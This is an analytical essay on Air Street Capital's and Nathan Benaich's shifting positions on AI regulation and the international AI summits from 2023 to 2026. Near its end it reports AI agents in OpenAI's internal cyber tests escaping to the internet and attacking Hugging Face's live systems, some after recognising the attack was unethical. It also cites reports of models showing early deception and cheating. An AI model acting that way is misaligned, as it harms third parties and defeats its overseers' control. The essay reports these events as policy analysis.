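Air Street advised opponents to collect evidence from founders, answer the best safety research and propose alternatives, because asking legislators to do "literally nothing" would fail. It also criticised two arguments it had used itself in 2023. It wrote that regulatory capture was real but too complicated an argument to persuade politicians, and that large technology companies had mostly failed to shape the rules that affected them. It accepted the principle of regulating applications rather than technology "to an extent", but noted that governments already regulate radio frequencies and combustion engines at the level of the technology. Air Street also softened its earlier claim about GDPR, and now doubted that the largest companies' advantage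 over smaller competitors had been worth their legal costs.

Legislators removed several of the disputed provisions from SB 1047, and Anthropic supported the amended bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Marcus, in *Why California's AI safety bill should (still) be signed into law*, had quoted Bengio's view that the law would show innovation could continue "while forcing some safety precautions". California later passed Wiener's next attempt, SB 53, which emphasised disclosure, had weaker enforcement, and was closer than SB 1047 to the promises made at Seoul.

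### The forecast on global governance

In October 2023, before the first summit, Air Street's State of AI Report made this prediction for the following year: "We see limited progress on global AI governance beyond high-level voluntary commitments." TIME (2023) printed the prediction verbatim. Benaich was slightly more hopeful in his launch essay, Air Street Press' *Welcome to the State of AI Report* (2023), writing that the British summit might help "crystallize" ideas about global governance.

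The 2024 report scored the forecast "YES", explaining, "The commitments from Bletchley and Seoul summits remain voluntary and high-level." The verdict is reasonable, although "high-level" is harder to defend for a text that required each company to publish a document by a fixed date.

It was also an easy forecast to get right. The State of AI Report (2026) says that a good forecast names an event, a threshold and a deadline, and that predicting that "nothing unusual happens would score well and say nothing". This one had a deadline but no threshold for "limited". The State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* classes it as policy. The firm scored 67% on its policy forecasts for 2018–2024, counting partial successes as half, so its 38% for geopolitics is a poor guide here. The State of AI Report's *The Calls We Got Right* gives the firm's later reading of the result: "The diplomacy moved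 faster than the institutions capable of enforcement."

The 2024 report treated the summits more patiently than the June newsletter had. Its summary said that global governance efforts had stalled while national and regional regulation advanced. But in the slide on the summits, Benaich and Chalmers presented Bletchley Park as the start of "a bigger process" and wondered whether "more motivated governments" could preserve the momentum. France looked less committed to that process, they wrote, because it was "keen to move the discussion away from safety" and had called its own meeting the AI Action Summit.

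## Paris, February 2025: approval of the turn from safety to opportunity

Benaich liked the change of direction that he and Chalmers had expected from France. In his newsletter of 2 March 2025, Air Street Press (2025), he contrasted the British summit's focus on safety with a Paris meeting that was "reportedly more of a trade show for AI opportunities". He praised a "punchy speech (which I loved)" by JD Vance, the American vice-president, summarising it as a warning that too much caution could hold back progress and quoting Vance's remark that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. He added that readers could imagine the reaction of "Team Safety", which by his account had little place in the speech or the conference.

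Benaich's use of "reportedly" suggests that he was relying on other people's accounts of the event. He openly approved only of the speech. He called the summit a trade show but did not say whether he thought governments should hold one. He did not mention the companies' safety frameworks anywhere in the passage, although they were due by the Paris meeting and Air Street had doubted the promises made at Seoul.

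### Vance's speech

Vance spoke on 11 February, three weeks after taking office. President Trump had already signed an order that rescinded earlier AI directives and was meant to remove regulatory barriers. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists the order among the main policy events of 2025, along with the first measures of the EU's AI Act, which took effect nine days before the speech.

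Vance told the delegates that he had come to discuss AI opportunity, and that safety had been the subject of an earlier conference. He said the United States led the world in AI and intended to stay ahead, and that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. He also acknowledged that safety concerns would not disappear altogether, a qualification that Benaich omitted.

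Much of this matched what Air Street had argued since 2023. Vance complained about the legal costs that the GDPR imposes on small companies. He advised leaders to be suspicious when large incumbents ask for safety rules, as Air Street had been of the Frontier Model Forum. He also warned against technology partnerships with authoritarian governments, clearly meaning China. An investor in young Western companies had good reasons to welcome these positions, although Benaich did not give any.

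The speech was less encouraging for Europe. Vance wanted the most powerful systems built in America on American chips, and invited other countries to become partners and customers. Elsewhere in the same newsletter, Benaich worried that the United States was pulling further ahead and might withdraw from Europe's defence, but he did not connect that worry with the speech.

### What the summit produced

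About 60 countries, including France, India and China, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused. The British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. Britain's objection differed from Vance's because Britain wanted the statement to say more about national security risks. At Seoul, ministers had hoped to have proposals on thresholds for severe risk ready for Paris, but the statement contained none.

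Bengio's panel finished its first full International AI Safety Report in time for the summit, but the organisers confined it to a side event, which supports Benaich's remark about sidelining.

Money received far more attention. Macron announced €109 billion of investment in French AI, most of it private. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, set a target of €200 billion for Europe, including €20 billion for very large computing centres that the Commission calls gigafactories. Progress on the gigafactories has been slow. Benaich wrote in October 2026 that the EU's initial contribution to them was €1 billion, within a plan that sought up to €10 billion from governments and at least €20 billion from private investors. The rest may still arrive, but Benaich had complained in March 2025 about this kind of gap between announcements and spending.

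Several people who follow AI safety called the summit a failure. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called it a "missed opportunity" and wanted more urgency about security risks and economic disruption. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz called it an "anti-safety summit". Vance's advice about incumbents applies to Amodei, whose company could gain from rules that smaller competitors would struggle to meet. But that is only a reason to examine Amodei's argument, just as Benaich's shareholdings are a reason to examine Benaich's.

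The Paris summit achieved little as a continuation of the work begun at Bletchley Park but did rather well at attracting investment to France, so whether it failed depends on its purpose. Peter Wildeford, a forecaster who writes about AI policy, expected the mood to change again, in which case the victory Benaich was celebrating would be temporary.

### Chinese hospitals and European press releases

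Benaich's comments on Europe, before and after the summit passage, explain more of his thinking. He hoped the continent was going through a "profound vibe shift" towards competitiveness, but he doubted the European Commission's new plan. He responded to its promise to cut red tape by 25% with "(how?)" and questioned whether sustainability reporting was what held Europe back.

He then turned to China, where Beijing was backing the rapid spread of DeepSeek's models. Citing the Financial Times, he wrote that the main cloud providers, at least six carmakers, and several local governments and hospitals had moved to use them. A doctor at a public hospital in Hubei told the newspaper that the hospital's leadership had ordered staff to use DeepSeek as an arbiter when two doctors disagreed about a patient's treatment. Benaich found this a striking contrast with Europe's habit of "drafting press releases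 about competitiveness".

The hospital example shows fast adoption, but the newsletter gives no evidence that patients did better. Benaich did not comment on the risk, although Air Street's own example of a dangerous use in 2023 had been medical advice. His comparison was also uneven, because he compared a European planning document with Chinese deployments and gave no figures for AI use in European hospitals or companies.

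His remedies were more conventional than the Chinese example might suggest. He called it "existential" for Europe to help its own companies succeed in AI, defence and energy. He said governments should buy faster, set aside significant budgets for new suppliers, modernise infrastructure, attract and keep skilled immigrants, and make it easier to start companies based on university inventions. He did not call for the repeal of the AI Act. None of his proposals needed an international summit, which may be why he wrote so little about this one.

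Air Street had an interest here too, since it invests in European defence companies and Benaich wanted governments to buy from such companies. As an example of American support for newer suppliers, he cited the US Army's $22 billion programme for soldiers' headsets, which the young defence company Anduril was taking over from Microsoft.

### The case for adoption before Paris

Long before the summit, Air Street had wanted governments to concentrate on using AI. In *AI fairy unicorn kingdom*, an Air Street Press essay written while Labour was in opposition, the firm complained that politicians of all parties offered either small spending commitments or "the hypothetical regulation of outputs". It thought their plans became "murkier" when they had to set priorities, buy technology and change how government worked.

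Labour took office in July 2024 and asked Matt Clifford, the chair of ARIA, to draw up a plan for using AI to raise growth and productivity. Chalmers attended a discussion at 10 Downing Street, and the firm published its written advice in full on Air Street Press as *Rediscovering the UK's AI ambition*. It mainly recommended that government act as a customer and mostly stop investing directly in start-ups. The firm wrote that public spending was about 45% of GDP, but that a young company could spend well over a year on an unsuccessful bid. The advice covers most of the remedies in the Paris newsletter in more detail.

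| Subject | Advice to the British government, 2024 | Newsletter, March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Procurement | Test early products in rounds, pay start-ups for taking part, and offer a real multi-year contract at the end | Buy faster, with significant budgets for new suppliers |
| University spinouts | A standard deal, usually for 1–5% of the shares, with funding penalties for universities that refuse | Remove obstacles to companies based on university inventions |
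| Infrastructure | Restore the cancelled national supercomputer and give young companies quick access | Modernise, build and buy anew |
| Skilled immigration | No proposal | Attract and retain skilled people |

Some of the 2024 advice concerned investors like Benaich. Air Street wanted the British Business Bank, which supports venture funds with public money, to accept funds run by a single partner. It also proposed a public fund to invest alongside small managers who could not afford to maintain their stakes in successful companies, with the managers taking a share of the profit. Air Street has a single partner, so it had an interest in the outcome. But the firm, already on its second fund, also argued that managers with a record over one or two funds should no longer need public support.

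This is good evidence that Air Street wanted the British government to emphasise adoption, but much weaker evidence that the firm wanted international summits to stop discussing safety, which the submission does not mention. The firm left out regulators' expertise because it expected others to cover the subject.

The British government also combined the two aims. In the foreword to its *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, published a month before the Paris summit, the technology secretary wrote that Britain should lead in seizing the opportunities of AI "as we have done on AI safety".

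### Diffusion in the panel and the 2025 report

Air Street returned to the theme in June 2025 at RAAIS, the annual AI conference that Benaich organises. Air Street Press' *AI, power, and politics* (2025) summarises a panel there with Lionel Laurent of Bloomberg, Chris Yiu of Meta and Benedict Macon-Cooney of the Tony Blair Institute. Under the heading "Diffusion is destiny", the firm highlighted the view that spreading AI through the economy would matter as much as inventing it. Governments could help by making it easier for public bodies to adopt AI and by treating computing power and health data as national infrastructure.

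Yiu said the EU's AI Act had begun as regulation of risky applications but ended up regulating the underlying technology. Air Street had made the same complaint in 2023, but Yiu led European policy for a company that develops that technology. Macon-Cooney argued that most countries could not own every layer of AI and should choose where they needed control. Nobody on the panel worked mainly on AI safety.

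The firm's own conclusion was milder than its March newsletter. Air Street wrote that technology companies could no longer "move fast, break things, ignore regulators", and that "bureaucratic hand-wringing" would not work either. The second phrase echoes Vance, but in Paris he had not advised companies against the first approach.

That October, *State of AI Report 2025* (Benaich, 2025) described AI as an instrument of national strategy. The United States was promoting exports of a complete package of American chips, models, software and standards. A country that bought a data centre could therefore still depend on foreign suppliers for everything running inside it. According to *The Year AI Went Industrial*, a review of the report, the main obstacles to AI's economic potential had shifted from technology to capital, politics and physics.

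The safety section focused on behaviour that researchers could test, such as whether a model hides unwanted actions. Air Street Capital reported that some laboratories had introduced unprecedented protections, while others had missed their own deadlines or "quietly abandoned testing protocols". Outside safety organisations had annual budgets smaller than what the leading laboratories together spent in a day. Seven months after teasing "Team Safety" about its exclusion from Paris, the firm published evidence for some of that group's worries. The report's online summary discusses national strategy and safety but does not name any summit.

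### Delhi and the move to other forums

India's AI Impact Summit in February 2026 went further in the direction Paris had taken. BOOM's *India's AI Summit Was a Trade Fair Dressed in Sanskrit* lists more than 20 heads of state, delegates from 88 countries and 250,000 registered visitors. It argues that the summit promised welfare for all but delivered investment announcements. Digital India's *Nationwide Momentum in Chip Design as India Prepares Workforce for AI Age* (2026), a government account, instead reports "strong global endorsement" of the country's vision for responsible AI.

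Benaich did not mention the Delhi summit in his next newsletter, the April issue from Air Street Press, although it covers 1 February to 7 April and includes a $600 million investment in Neysa, an Indian cloud company. None of the titles that Air Street Press published in 2026 up to the October report refers to the summit either, although they include a letter from the Munich Security Conference, held the same month as the summit. Delhi was a bigger trade show than Paris, so his silence suggests that he had cared more about Vance's message than about summits becoming trade shows.

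Bengio's panel published its second report shortly before the Delhi summit. He told Transformer (*Yoshua Bengio*, 2026) that several concerns had been "only theoretical until this year", and that some frontier models now showed early signs of deception and cheating. Discussion of how to respond was spreading to other meetings. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tabassi, Renda and Wyckoff, 2026) summarises a dialogue about the summer's summits. It describes a United Nations forum that was making progress and a Chinese effort to build an alternative institution. Participants in the dialogue generally agreed that the world needed independent evaluation of AI beyond the government safety institutes.

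Benaich expected international attention to follow a crisis. In February 2026 Air Street Press repeated his forecast that a deepfake or a cyberattack by AI agents would cause the first emergency debate on AI security at NATO or the United Nations. In the same issue, it said the consensus for building AI "at all costs" was breaking down, with the Pentagon in conflict with Anthropic over military uses and American states resisting new data centres. Three months later, Air Street Press thought Washington had moved in a single quarter from "deceleration" to planning a huge expansion of computing power, which supports at least Wildeford's view that political moods about AI do not last.

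### Safety returns as a question of control

Some of the evidence that most impressed Benaich in 2026 came from the British AI Security Institute, which was created at Bletchley Park. In April he highlighted the institute's tests of models in simulated cyberattacks, and an official estimate that an AI-assisted break-in to a network would cost an extra £65. He called the estimate one of the quarter's "most policy-consequential" safety findings. In May he reported that Anthropic's Mythos had completed the institute's 32-step attack on a simulated company in three of ten attempts. He noted that the simulation had no active defenders, but concluded that frontier AI had crossed a threshold in offensive cyber operations.

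The Trump administration was also taking more interest in dangerous capabilities. An executive order in June 2026 proposed a voluntary arrangement that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) concludes that it amounted to licensing in practice. That month the government also barred foreign nationals from using two of Anthropic's models. Anthropic suspended both for everyone to comply, and restored them on 1 July.

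Despite Vance's warning against regulation, his own government did intervene. It acted at the national level, partly to control who could use American technology, rather than through the shared safety standards discussed at Seoul. Fried's *Who Governs the Machine* argues that a debate once confined to innovation, safety and regulation had become a contest over sovereignty, and that the June controls shocked Europe.

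Benaich drew a similar lesson in the State of AI Report of October 2026. He wrote that Washington could withdraw a critical technology immediately, so Europe needed enough capability of its own to keep essential work running and to bargain. By then he had a concrete example of the dependence on the United States that came with Vance's offer of partnership.

The report's safety section describes a more serious incident, in which AI agents reached the internet during OpenAI's internal tests of cyber capabilities and broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 700 agents joined the attack after receiving tasks that were accidentally impossible, and some had recognised that the attack was unethical before joining. Benaich concluded that people must monitor what agents do as well as what they write in their reasoning. He also wanted defenders to have better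 access to powerful models, because safeguards on commercial ones had blocked Hugging Face's investigation.

In Britain, the incident again raised the question Air Street had asked after Seoul. In a parliamentary letter, the government was asked whether companies' voluntary commitments were still sufficient or whether it was considering new legal requirements.

Benaich has moved closer to supporting such requirements, but he does not go that far. He now treats severe misuse and loss of control over agents as practical problems. When Amodei and employees of frontier laboratories called for slower progress and international coordination, Benaich asked who could order a pause, what would allow work to restart and how anyone would verify compliance, rather than accusing them of hand-wringing. He added, "It won't be easy." But in his launch essay he endorses no law or treaty, and does not suggest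 that another summit could answer those questions.

A month later, on 9 November 2026, six countries and ten companies signed Macron's new international agreement, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). France had put safety back into the title, as Wildeford's forecast had implied it would. The signatories, including OpenAI and Anthropic, promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share warnings about serious incidents. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Unlike the commitments made at Seoul, the Call has no deadlines.
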